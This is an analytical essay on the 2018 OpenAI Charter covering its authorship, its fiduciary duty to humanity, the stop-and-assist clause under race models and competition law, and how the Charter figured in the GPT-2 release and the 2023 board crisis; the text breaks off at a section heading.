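# The OpenAI Charter of 2018 and the duties it placed on leadership

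## What the Charter says and who wrote it

The OpenAI Charter is a one-page statement of principles published in April 2018 by OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind ChatGPT. The Charter states OpenAI's mission, commits the company to four principles, and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI), the kind of AI it hopes to build. People quote the document mostly for its line that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity", and for its promise to stop competing with a safety-minded rival and help it if that rival comes close to AGI first.

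Elon Musk, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever and others founded OpenAI in December 2015 as a nonprofit research lab. Its registered purpose, which the advocacy group Public Citizen (2024) quoted to California's attorney general, was to advance digital intelligence for humanity's benefit, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founders announced a $1 billion funding commitment, a figure Musk had pressed for because he thought $100 million would look hopeless beside Google's spending. The nonprofit received far less than $1 billion. Fortune's *OpenAI emails show Elon Musk backed plans to become for-profit business* (2024) reported that, by OpenAI's count, Musk gave under $45 million and everyone else together gave a little over $90 million.

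By 2017 the researchers had concluded that they needed far more computing power. Sutskever wrote to Musk that June that the smallest computing cluster a serious lab could work with had grown 10 to 100 times, because hundreds of chips could now share a single experiment. A month later he wanted to expand OpenAI's 600 graphics processors to 5,000, and guessed that AGI would take less than $10 billion of hardware. These emails are the founders' own words, but OpenAI (2024) published them to rebut a lawsuit by Musk, so the selection favours OpenAI.

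Talks about a for-profit company began that summer and collapsed in September over control. By OpenAI's account, Musk wanted majority equity and the post of chief executive. Altman later testified that Musk also wanted control to pass to his children after his death, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). Musk maintained that he gave purely for charity and that Altman had reassured him about the for-profit talk, Quartz (2026) reported from the same trial. The jury sided with OpenAI, whose lawyers argued that Musk had known of the plans and sued too late, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). In January 2018 Musk told the others that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". OpenAI says he proposed merging it into Tesla before he resigned as co-chair of the board, and ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*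 gives the same sequence. He left on February 20, about seven weeks before the Charter came out.

### The mission and the definition of AGI

The Charter defines OpenAI's mission as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". OpenAI would try to build AGI itself, but would also count the mission as fulfilled "if our work aids others to achieve this outcome". This is an unusual brief for a chief executive, who can fulfill it even if someone else builds AGI first.

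The wording still requires OpenAI's work to have helped. On a strict reading, the mission would be unfulfilled if a rival built beneficial AGI entirely alone, which is odd and probably not what anyone intended. The requirement does fit with the later promise to assist a leading rival as well as stop competing with it.

The Charter defines AGI in economic terms, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", so it makes no difference whether a machine is conscious or reasons the way people do. A draft that Altman emailed to Musk on April 2, 2018 had the word "creative" before "work". A system that wrote, designed and programmed better than people might have met that definition without being able to do plumbing. The published version covers all paid work, and how much manual skill a system needs depends on how one counts that work.

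OpenAI did not specify whether "most" work meant most jobs, most hours or most wages, or whether the humans in the comparison were average workers or experts. It also did not name anyone to decide when a system qualifies as AGI. An outsider who wanted to hold OpenAI to its promises about AGI would first have to convince others that AGI existed or was close.

### The four principles

Every promise in the Charter has the same subject, "we". In April 2018 that meant one nonprofit corporation, OpenAI, Inc., so the work of keeping the promises fell to its board and executives. OpenAI gave no particular officer responsibility for any clause, and set out no procedure for reporting on compliance or settling disputes about meaning. Nobody else took on a duty. Even the rival that received OpenAI's help would owe nothing in return, at least until the two sides signed an agreement. The commitments look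 like this:

| Principle | What leaders must do | Could an outsider tell if they failed? |
|---|---|---|
| Broadly distributed benefits | Use any influence over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit | Hardly; there is no agreed measure of benefit to all |
| Broadly distributed benefits | Avoid enabling uses that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power | In part, from products and known customers; "unduly" is a judgement |
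| Broadly distributed benefits | Put the duty to humanity first and minimise conflicts of interest | Rarely; stakes and motives are mostly private |
| Long-term safety | Do the research that makes AGI safe, and get other labs to adopt it | In part, from publications |
| Long-term safety | Stop competing with a safety-minded rival that is close to AGI, and assist it | In part; rivalry is visible, private forecasts are not |
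| Technical leadership | Stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities | Yes, by comparing models |
| Cooperative orientation | Work with other research and policy institutions | Only if cooperation stopped altogether |
| Cooperative orientation | Provide public goods, with less research publishing over time | Yes, by looking at what OpenAI releases |

Outsiders can most easily check the Charter's promises to stay at the frontier of AI and to provide public goods while publishing less. An ordinary technology company would want to be at the frontier, and would probably publish less, even without a charter. The promises that might require OpenAI to give up money or position are much harder for outsiders to check.

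The clause on concentration of power covers "AI or AGI", so it applied from the day of publication and to every product since. It grew out of a dispute in September 2017, when Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that the company he proposed would give him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", and that OpenAI existed partly to avoid an AGI dictatorship. They objected to any structure that would let someone become a dictator if they chose. The Charter has no provision on structure. In it, OpenAI promised to use whatever influence it obtained for the benefit of all, but left open how much influence it might hold and who inside the company would wield it.

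The Charter addresses conflicts of interest in the same sentence in which it says OpenAI will need "substantial resources". On March 25, 2018, Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, wrote to Musk that Altman was already working on a way for four or five large companies to invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. OpenAI also left its old phrase about being unconstrained by financial return out of the Charter. The programmer Simon Willison compared successive versions of OpenAI's formal mission statement and found that the phrase remained there into 2021.

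This clause requires leaders to "minimize" conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders, which implies that some will remain. OpenAI judges how many are tolerable, and outsiders seldom see the evidence. Some of it became public through a lawsuit. *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026) reports Brockman's testimony that his stake in OpenAI was worth nearly $30 billion, along with a 2017 journal entry in which he asked himself what would take him to $1 billion. Brockman maintained that the mission had always been his main motive, which may be true, but the Charter gives readers no way to tell.

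In the Charter, OpenAI said it expected safety and security concerns to reduce how much research it published, which at the time was most of it. Sutskever had already written in 2016 that "it will make sense to start being less open" as AI came closer, in an email that Fortune quoted. According to Willison, OpenAI also removed a line about wanting to "openly share our plans and capabilities" from its mission statement in 2018.

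OpenAI forecast in the Charter that it would publish less of its research, and it soon did. In an interview for Tech Brew's *On OpenAI's 5th birthday, we chatted with co-founder Greg Brockman* (2020), Brockman described the decision not to open-source GPT-2, a language model OpenAI announced in 2019, as the "canonical moment" in learning that publishing everything wasn't necessarily good. Because OpenAI had announced that it would become more secretive, doing so did not in itself break the Charter. Its reasons for secrecy matter more, since it named safety and security as grounds for withholding research and did not mention commercial advantage. Outsiders can see that OpenAI withheld a paper but usually can't see why. OpenAI also wrote that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important, but it did not quite promise to share more of it.

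### A fiduciary duty to humanity

A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act in the interest of someone else, or of a stated purpose, rather than one's own. Trustees owe one to the beneficiaries of a trust, and company directors ordinarily owe theirs to shareholders. If the duty is breached, shareholders can vote directors out or sue them, and beneficiaries can take a trustee to court. Humanity can't do any of this because it has no standing to sue and no seat at a board meeting. Its eight billion members also disagree about what is good for them.

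Charities raise a milder version of the same problem, because they have no owners. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that a nonprofit's directors owe their duties to its purposes, and that typically only the directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce those duties. The closest legal equivalent to OpenAI's duty to humanity was therefore its directors' duty to the nonprofit's stated purpose, with an attorney general as the outside enforcer. In January 2024, Public Citizen doubted that the nonprofit was keeping to its purpose, so it wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and urged him to investigate whether to seek the nonprofit's dissolution, a decision that was his to make.

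The chapter also describes purpose trusts, which serve a cause and have no beneficiaries. Nobody would otherwise be able to police the trustees, so the trust's creator must appoint an enforcer, and if they don't, a court will. This seems to me the most telling comparison, because lawyers already know that a duty without a beneficiary needs an enforcer, and the OpenAI Charter doesn't provide one.

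 Whatever force the phrase acquired in law came from other documents.

The phrase came from a plan for the organisation that Brockman sent Musk on January 31, 2018. One section was headed "Moral high ground", which Brockman called "our biggest tool". Its first item was to try to remain a nonprofit, because "our fiduciary duty should be to humanity". The Charter, released ten weeks later, included the duty but not the aim of remaining a nonprofit. Brockman had given the duty as a reason for a particular legal form, but the Charter presents it on its own, as a rule that leaders should put humanity's interest first when it conflicts with somebody else's. The word "primary" implies that leaders have other duties too, perhaps to donors, staff or investors, but OpenAI did not list them.

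Employees can still quote a rule of priority in a meeting, and a director can cite it when voting against a profitable plan. But the people it binds also judge whether they have kept it. Wang reported that at the 2026 trial, Brockman answered questions about OpenAI's "original charter", a phrase that could also mean its certificate of incorporation, the state filing that created the nonprofit. Brockman called the mission "still accurate" and denied breaching any duty to humanity, arguing that OpenAI's structure had produced "the most well-resourced nonprofit in history". Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, asked whose mission it was, though neither he nor Brockman had a mandate to answer for humanity.

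### Leading and standing aside

Under the Charter's principle of technical leadership, OpenAI "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", since policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Under the principle of long-term safety, it must stop competing if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project gets close to AGI first. OpenAI's example of a trigger was a better-than-even chance of success within two years. Leaders therefore have to keep OpenAI at the forefront of AI development while being ready to stop competing.

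In principle, OpenAI can stay at the cutting edge and still keep its promise to help a careful rival that is close to succeeding. A lab can be among the best two or three in the world and still see another pull ahead. The Charter's stated reason for leading is to be "effective at addressing AGI's impact on society", and if such a rival is about to succeed, OpenAI may serve that purpose better by helping than by racing. Brockman expressed the underlying view in a remark that opponents of OpenAI's restructuring quote in Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*: "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". In a sense, the promise even depends on OpenAI being a leading lab, because a lab that has fallen far behind gives up little by withdrawing and its help is of little use to the rival.

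The founders had another reason for wanting to lead, which doesn't appear in the Charter. In July 2017 Sutskever wrote that OpenAI should have the best AI results each year and "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage", and that with enough funding it had a real chance of "setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Someone who wants to lead for that reason will find it painful to let anybody else set those conditions. In their September 2017 email, Sutskever and Brockman also said they shared Musk's worry that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, could create an AGI dictatorship. DeepMind was then the obvious candidate to build AGI first. If OpenAI's leaders did not regard it as value-aligned, the Charter's promise to stand aside would not have applied to it.

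Financial pressure also makes it harder to stop competing. Staying at the frontier takes capital, and investors who supply it usually expect the company to go on competing. The better OpenAI does at technical leadership, the more it has to give up by stopping. The Charter can reconcile the two duties in principle by treating technical leadership as a means, but I don't think any wording could have ensured that OpenAI's leaders would still see it that way after years of pursuing it.

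### Who wrote it

The Charter lists no authors. OpenAI presented it as a strategy it had refined over two years, with feedback from "many people internal and external to OpenAI". The surviving emails show where several of the ideas had circulated earlier, but this is only indirect evidence of who wrote the text.

Brockman's email of January 2018 comes closest to an outline of the Charter. Besides the duty to humanity, it lists more work on safety, trusted policy advice to governments and public goods for researchers, all of which have counterparts in the Charter. Brockman also raised a version of the Charter's concern about racing, writing that OpenAI was "not willing to destroy the world in a down-to-the-wire race" and that "it doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies". The Charter's insistence on strong technical results and its expectation of less openness appear in Sutskever's earlier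 emails.

Altman handled at least some of the consultation. When he sent Musk the draft on April 2, he said OpenAI planned to release it the following week and asked for his thoughts. Musk, who had left the board six weeks before, replied "Sounds fine" within the hour. The draft was almost identical to the published text. Apart from the deletion of "creative", the changes were trivial ("assiduously" became "diligently", for instance), so any arguments that shaped the Charter had taken place before April 2.

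Dario Amodei, who led safety work at OpenAI and now runs its competitor Anthropic, is the only person whom reporting ties to a specific clause. Tech Brew, in its account of a New Yorker investigation in April 2026, reported that Amodei's notes from his time at OpenAI show him advocating a "merge and assist" clause in the Charter, another name for the promise to stop competing and start assisting. He made the clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. This doesn't establish that he drafted it, and Brockman's email suggests that others at OpenAI were already at least partly receptive to the idea.

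## How the promise to assist a rival would work

OpenAI wrote the stop-and-assist clause because it feared that the last stretch before AGI would become a race "without time for adequate safety precautions". A lab may know how to test a dangerous system and still skip the tests because a competitor is a few months behind. OpenAI's remedy was to stop competing if a careful rival was about to reach AGI first.

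### The conditions and the trigger

The promise covers "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project", which could be a government programme, a university consortium or a company. It is harder to tell whether a project fits the two adjectives. OpenAI did not specify whose values the project must share, and "safety-conscious" describes an attitude, so a lab that worried constantly about safety and still built something dangerous would seem to qualify. OpenAI also did not say who would decide, which leaves its own leaders to assess a competitor when a favourable verdict could mean losing their business. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) argues that "no goalposts exist", and that this is a more basic problem than the possibility of OpenAI moving them, which critics sometimes worry about.

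The Charter's closest thing to a threshold is "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", which OpenAI offered only as what a typical condition "might be". In estimating that chance, OpenAI could draw on its own research but would see little of a rival's unreleased work. The rival knows its own progress, but it might exaggerate it to be rid of a competitor, or hide it if it distrusts OpenAI. Outside forecasters have less at stake but also less information. The estimate also depends on whether success means building AGI or building it safely. A lab with a 60% chance of building AGI, and a 50% chance of keeping it under control if it does, has only a 30% chance of building it safely.

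Whether OpenAI must assist a rival can depend on how the words "before we do" are read. Suppose a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI has a 55% chance. The rival meets the suggested trigger, but OpenAI does too, which makes it unclear whether the rival has come close "before we do".

If "before we do" means "before we come close", OpenAI would have no duty to assist a rival that passed 50% in the autumn if OpenAI had passed it in the spring, even if the rival has since moved ahead. If it means "before we build AGI", the clause applies in that case, but it would also apply to a rival at 51% when OpenAI stood at 90%, which surely nobody intended. A more sensible reading is that the rival must be likely to finish first. Suppose the rival has a 60% chance of success within two years and OpenAI has a 55% chance. If these chances are independent and the cases in which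 both succeed are split evenly, the rival finishes first 43.5% of the time, OpenAI does 38.5% of the time, and neither finishes within two years in the remaining 18%. The rival is then more likely than OpenAI to finish first, but its chance of doing so within the two years is still below 50%.

The purpose of the clause favours applying it here, because two labs whose chances are five points apart are in the kind of late race OpenAI was worried about. But OpenAI's leaders could honestly read the text as allowing them to continue, and nobody can estimate such chances to within five points. If the rival had published the same promise, each lab might think the other was ahead, and both would stop. More likely, each would think itself ahead and neither would stop.

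The Charter doesn't clearly define "stop competing" or "start assisting" either. To stop competing might mean only ending work on frontier models, or also withdrawing ChatGPT from sale and no longer bidding against the rival for researchers and chips. Assistance could range from lending a few safety researchers to handing over the whole company. OpenAI left these specifics to "case-by-case agreements", so the rival would have a say in them and presumably could refuse the help.

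### Why standing down might make AGI safer

In another invented example, a leading lab wants 12 months of safety testing before it finishes its system, and its nearest rival is 6 months behind. If the rival keeps competing, the leader can test for only 6 months before it loses its lead. If the rival stops competing, the leader can test for all 12 months, and the rival's staff might help.

The leader gets those extra months only if it believes the promise. It has to plan its testing before it can be sure that the rival has stopped, and it would lose the lead if it were wrong. A leader that only partly believes the promise may well finish in 6 months to protect its lead.

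Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modeled the same logic mathematically in *Racing to the Precipice*. Each team has a capability c and chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

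Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the top two differ by Δ. If the leader's safety level is s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ to overtake, and that is also roughly what winning would then be worth to it. If it holds back, it gets s(1 − e), where e measures its hostility to the leader. The runner-up therefore does better by overtaking unless Δ is at least e times s, so the highest safety level the leader can keep without being overtaken is Δ/e. With a lead of 0.5, the leader can keep half of full safety against a bitter rival (e = 1) and full safety against a rival half as hostile.

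If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1 and enmity is total, the model gives a 67% chance of disaster with two teams and 75% with three. If the runner-up withdraws from a two-team race, the race is over and the leader takes every precaution. With three teams, the leader must still keep ahead of the remaining team, and the chance of disaster falls only to 50%. These figures are not forecasts, since the model leaves out almost everything about real labs, but a third lab would also limit the benefit of withdrawal in practice. If a third lab in the invented example were 7 months behind the leader, the second lab's withdrawal, however sincere, would give the leader one extra month of testing. By stopping, OpenAI can give a leader only as much extra time as separates OpenAI from the next lab.

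This makes the "assist" half of the promise more important than it looks. Even if nobody withdraws, halving the enmity among the three teams cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 53%, nearly as much as the runner-up's withdrawal does. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries or merging into joint projects. A lab that already expects its rival to help it, and to share in the outcome, has less to fear from losing.

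Their result on information fits the clause less well. Danger in the model is lowest when no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. With three bitter teams, ignorance lowers the chance of disaster from 75% to 67%. But OpenAI can't apply its trigger without learning how close a rival has come, and if it then kept racing, learning this might have made things worse. The model's safest case is probably unattainable anyway, because a lab on the verge of AGI would hardly be ignorant of its own capability. Later work also gives a reason for disclosure. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster, and hidden capabilities make it harder for them to keep to a slower pace.

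*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants chose between safe and unsafe development while competing against an opponent. Their choices depended on what the opponent had just done and on who was ahead, and those who had fallen behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option. The stop-and-assist clause would require OpenAI to show restraint in that same position. The participants were not a company board and had made no public promise, so the finding doesn't predict what OpenAI would do. But it is a decent reason to make the promise before anyone knows who will be behind.

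### Microsoft's veto

Microsoft, OpenAI's first large outside investor, reportedly obtained the power to block one way of keeping the promise. According to Tech Brew, Amodei, who had pressed for the clause, discovered as the 2019 deal closed that Microsoft could veto a merger of the kind he wanted. A merger was a plausible form of assistance, since OpenAI and Anthropic discussed one in 2023, as Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

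Amodei objected to the deal's terms and to how Altman had handled it. *Gods and Demons* (2025), a chapter of Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, lists Altman's lack of transparency about the deal among the behaviour that Amodei considered immoral and a possible danger to humanity. Altman's reported response was about safety in general and did not answer the complaint about the veto. According to Tech Brew, he said his "vibes" were a poor fit with much of traditional AI safety, and promised only that OpenAI would continue running projects that were at least "safety-adjacent". The account of the veto comes from reporting based largely on the notes of Amodei, who now runs a competitor, so the contract's wording would be better evidence.

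If the veto was as reported and covered only mergers, OpenAI could still have kept part of its promise by stopping the training of new models or sending researchers to help the rival. But a merger is the strongest assurance a leader could get, because a company that has joined it can't quietly resume the race. Microsoft had invested in the hope of a return, so it would have had strong reason to refuse a merger. Any rival that knew about the veto also had reason to doubt OpenAI's promise, and as the 12-month example shows, a promise the leader doubts leads to little testing.

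### Competition law

Governments generally punish agreements between rival companies not to compete. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements in restraint of trade. Courts treat some of them, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, so no good purpose can excuse them. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits.

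The law treats OpenAI's promise to stop competing differently from its promise to assist a rival. A company may generally decide by itself to stop making something. Felstead argues that a commitment only to stop competing might therefore escape Section 1, which requires an agreement. But OpenAI also promises to assist the rival and to settle the details in agreements with it. A court could see this as two competitors agreeing to restrict output. Felstead does not call the clause illegal, since that would depend on the terms.

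American law offers a few partial protections. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act puts qualifying joint research under the rule of reason and limits the damages a plaintiff can win, but it excludes agreements that restrict output, which is the half of the promise that needs protecting. Companies can also ask the Department of Justice to review a specific proposal in advance. But in December 2024 the department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, and they have since asked for comments on a replacement.

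*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a paper by the lawyer Cullen O'Keefe, suggests a different route based on professional ethics. Agreements between competitors not to produce something are usually illegal per se, but a professional body for AI engineers, comparable to the American Medical Association, might forbid its members to build unsafe AI and have a court judge the ban under the rule of reason. The paper presents this only as an argument a court might consider. The argument would also do little for OpenAI's clause, which requires one company to give way to another even if its own work is safe.

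European competition law also applies to American labs that do business in Europe, and it allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, give the fullest analysis of the clause under Article 101(1), the EU's ban on agreements that restrict competition. They see little legal risk in a promise that OpenAI made alone. The risk arises if other labs make matching promises and regulators treat these as a common understanding. A lab could then be in breach before any lab had stopped competing. Hua and Belfield therefore advise OpenAI not to persuade competitors to follow its example. But a promise to stand aside would do more good if every leading lab made it.

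Carrying out the promise is riskier than making it. Hua and Belfield distinguish joint action, such as a merger or shared research, from steps OpenAI could take alone, such as slowing its work or moving researchers to safety work. They expect joint research to cause the most trouble if both labs could have built advanced AI independently, if they start cooperating late, and if the remaining labs are too weak to compete. Under OpenAI's suggested trigger, any agreement would come late in the race by design, and in the 60-and-55 case both labs could clearly have succeeded alone. The EU exemption for joint research, as it stood when they wrote, might not apply. It did not cover agreements that limited output, and where the new technology improved on an existing one, it required the partners' combined market share to be no more than 25%.

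OpenAI could still argue that the agreement's benefits outweigh its harm, but it would have to prove that the agreement directly produced those benefits. Hua and Belfield think ordinary cost savings would be easier to prove than safety gained by racing less, because competition law is based on the assumption that racing usually gives customers better products. They also say that an agreement is more likely to be lawful if plenty of competitors remain outside it, but that it then does less to reduce racing. A competition regulator would welcome the third team in Armstrong and colleagues' model, even though that team keeps the chance of disaster at 50%.

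The legally safest course is for OpenAI to slow down without discussing the timing or method with the leader. But most of the benefit disappears if the leader doesn't know it can take its time. OpenAI could announce the slowdown publicly, though even that carries some risk in Europe. The European Commission once took the preliminary view that shipping lines had broken competition law by announcing future price rises, even with no direct agreement between them. Hua and Belfield propose a compromise in which the labs cooperate early, the second lab's researchers stay employed but move to safety work, and some real competitors remain.

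Competition law does not excuse OpenAI from its promise to stop competing. A company can leave the race without a rival's consent, and according to both analyses, the ban on agreements does not cover a truly unilateral decision. But the law is a serious obstacle to assisting the leading project, and to making it confident enough in OpenAI's promise that it slows down.

### Whether the clause applies in late 2026

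According to Not For Private Gain's comparison of the terms, the commitment and the rest of the Charter survived OpenAI's 2025 restructuring, but OpenAI left the commitment out of the principles it published in April 2026. Anthropic is the obvious candidate for OpenAI's help. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, so a value-conscious rival may well be ahead, at least among released models. But such rankings measure test performance and can't settle which lab is closer to AGI, particularly when both have stronger unreleased systems.

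Some leaders in the field think AGI is close. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind expects it within two to three years. A month later, Digg reported that his co-founder Shane Legg gave "Minimal AGI" a 65% chance of arriving before 2028. That is a better-than-even chance well within two years, but "Minimal AGI" may not meet the Charter's definition of AGI.

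Legg's 65% is also his estimate of the chance that anyone at all will succeed. If OpenAI's trigger means a better-than-even chance of building AGI first, Anthropic would need more than three quarters of that 65%, with OpenAI, Google and everyone else sharing the rest. A narrow lead on a benchmark doesn't seem enough to justify that share. If the trigger means a better-than-even chance of building AGI at all, several labs could pass 50% together, and OpenAI would again have to decide who came close "before we do".

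Forecasters outside the labs give much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert answered 2050 and the median superforecaster (someone with a proven record of prediction) answered 2047. These answers are strong evidence of disagreement but weaker evidence against the trigger being met. The Charter requires only that AI outperform humans at most valuable work, not that it beat the best professionals in every occupation, so a system could meet the Charter's definition years before it met the institute's.

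Anthropic's claim to be "value-aligned" and "safety-conscious" is also open to argument. METR, which evaluates AI models, reviewed Anthropic's case that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. In October it called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR's best guess was still that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, which also counts against the idea that Anthropic was then close to AGI. The review is less decisive on whether Anthropic fits the clause's two adjectives, because OpenAI asked for a project with the right values and a concern for safety, not for proof that its models were aligned. Anthropic did let an outside group examine and criticise its evidence, as a safety-conscious lab would. Even so, OpenAI's leaders could reasonably hesitate over whether a lab that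 can't yet rule out misalignment deserves to have its strongest competitor stand aside.

On this evidence, the suggested trigger has probably not been met. Anthropic's own chance of building AGI within two years is more in doubt than its place in the rankings or its attitude to safety. But the better-informed estimates are close enough to the threshold that OpenAI's leaders could not dismiss the question without making their own forecast, which the Charter does not require them to publish.

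## How leaders and critics have used the Charter

Altman said in 2018 that OpenAI had published the Charter "so the public would hold us accountable". Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter against OpenAI's restructuring, quoted this remark back at him. But for the first five years, most references to the Charter came from OpenAI, which usually cited it to explain why people should trust one of its decisions.

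### GPT-2 and the early years

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers a model learns), trained to predict the next word in text from 8 million web pages. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations, so it withheld the full model and released a much smaller version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) quoted the Charter's forecast that safety and security concerns would reduce OpenAI's publishing, and suggested that GPT-2 might be the beginning of that reduction.

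The quotation showed that OpenAI had foreseen such a decision ten months earlier, but not that GPT-2 was dangerous enough to withhold, which OpenAI admitted it wasn't sure about. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) used that admission to argue for release. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the decision, arguing that AI research could progress sustainably only if researchers considered misuse before releasing a model. OpenAI conceded that others could reproduce GPT-2, so withholding it would mainly allow more time for discussion.

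OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. In May it published a model about a quarter of the full size and gave the two largest to outside partners to study. Nine months after the announcement, OpenAI released the full model and reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Researchers at Cornell had found that people rated the full model's text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the next largest, so releasing the full model seemed to add little risk. Another partner, the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, which the company considered too low to rely on alone.

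OpenAI used the Charter faithfully when it withheld the full GPT-2 model in early 2019. It gave a security reason for withholding the model, and it shared what it learned about misuse. Both fit the Charter's prediction that security concerns would reduce publishing and make it more important to share safety research. But OpenAI had no product to sell at the time, so the episode is weak evidence of what it would do when caution cost money.

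The Charter also mattered inside the company. The journalist Karen Hao spent three days at OpenAI's office for a February 2020 report in MIT Technology Review. The Next Web's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) relates her findings that OpenAI tied employees' pay to how well they adhered to the Charter, and that Brockman recited it "like scripture". Employees could therefore lose money by neglecting the Charter, although only the board could hold the chief executive to it. Hao also found a gap between OpenAI's public ideals and its private conduct, and described a company "obsessed with maintaining secrecy" and protecting its image. The Charter does not list protecting the company's image as a reason for secrecy.

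### An argument about incentives

In February 2023, three months after launching ChatGPT, OpenAI published *Planning for AGI and beyond*, an essay on how it meant to prepare for AGI. OpenAI wrote that it had tried to structure itself so that its incentives favoured a good outcome, and gave three examples: the stop-and-assist clause, the cap on investors' returns, and the nonprofit's power to override for-profit interests.

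The clause is an odd item in that list because it leaves everyone's incentives as they were, whereas a cap on returns reduces what investors can gain from a reckless launch. In the clause, OpenAI promises to act against the existing incentives when the time comes, but whether it does depends on who controls the company. OpenAI also described the clause mildly, as being about "assisting other organizations to advance safety instead of racing with them". A reader who didn't know the Charter might have thought this meant joint safety research, and probably wouldn't have guessed that OpenAI might have to give up building AGI. The essay also didn't mention Microsoft's reported veto over a merger.

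Three months later Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the nonprofit's "principal beneficiary is humanity, not OpenAI investors". That November, the nonprofit's directors, who owed their duty to humanity under that principle, removed him as chief executive.

### The board crisis of November 2023

On November 17, 2023, four directors removed Altman as chief executive: Sutskever, the technology executive Adam D'Angelo, the entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and the AI policy researcher Helen Toner. They announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board and reaffirmed their commitment to OpenAI's mission, but did not accuse him of breaking any particular clause of the Charter. Sutskever had written memos about Altman beforehand, and Tech Brew reported that one opened with a list of Altman's alleged patterns of behaviour, the first being "Lying".

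The directors' appeal to the mission therefore rested on an argument about oversight. If the chief executive misleads the board, the board can't tell whether the company is serving humanity, and its legal power over the company is of little use. The argument is good if the chief executive did mislead the board. But the directors published almost no evidence of this at the time, so employees had to weigh an unexplained accusation against the likely loss of their company.

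OpenAI's executives told the board that the company would collapse without Altman. Toner reportedly replied that a collapse could be consistent with the mission. Nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter that quoted the remark as proof that the directors were unfit to oversee the company. They threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Toner later told the Wall Street Journal that a company lawyer had warned the directors they would breach their fiduciary duties if OpenAI fell apart. She thought the warning was wrong because the nonprofit's mission came first.

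Toner's remark is hard to fault as a reading of the Charter, which puts the duty to humanity first and does not make the company's survival a goal in itself. A stronger objection is that if the staff had moved to Microsoft, they would have kept building the same technology for an ordinary company with no nonprofit above it and no promise to stand aside. The Charter's principle of technical leadership also counts against the board, because a nonprofit that had lost its researchers would have had little influence over AGI. On this view, the directors were right that the mission could justify destroying OpenAI, but had no reason to think that doing so then would serve it.

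Less charitable critics thought the employees were protecting their shares, which a pending sale would have let them cash in. OpenAI later called that claim "outrageous" and said nothing supported it. The employees' motives were probably mixed, and their letter is poor evidence either way, because both those who believed in the mission and those who wanted the money had reason to sign.

During the same days, directors discussed a merger with Anthropic, under which Anthropic's leaders would have run the combined company. Sutskever later testified that he opposed the idea, that the other directors were more receptive, and that the talks soon ended over practical obstacles. Nobody involved appears to have publicly tied the talks to the stop-and-assist clause, which fit the situation poorly. OpenAI, whose GPT-4 was then the strongest public model, was not trailing a rival that had come close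 to AGI, and the directors needed new leadership quickly. The talks still show that some directors were willing to consider handing OpenAI to a competitor, which is the kind of step the clause might one day require.

Altman returned within five days, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. A law firm that OpenAI's new board hired to review the affair concluded in March 2024 that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. It attributed their decision to a breakdown of trust rather than to concerns about product safety. OpenAI later told California's attorney general that the nonprofit had emerged "stronger than ever", with new independent directors, a stricter policy on conflicts of interest and a whistleblower hotline. Those changes may help a future board learn what is going on, but they don't help much if the staff can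 again reverse the board's decision by threatening to resign.

### The former employees' brief

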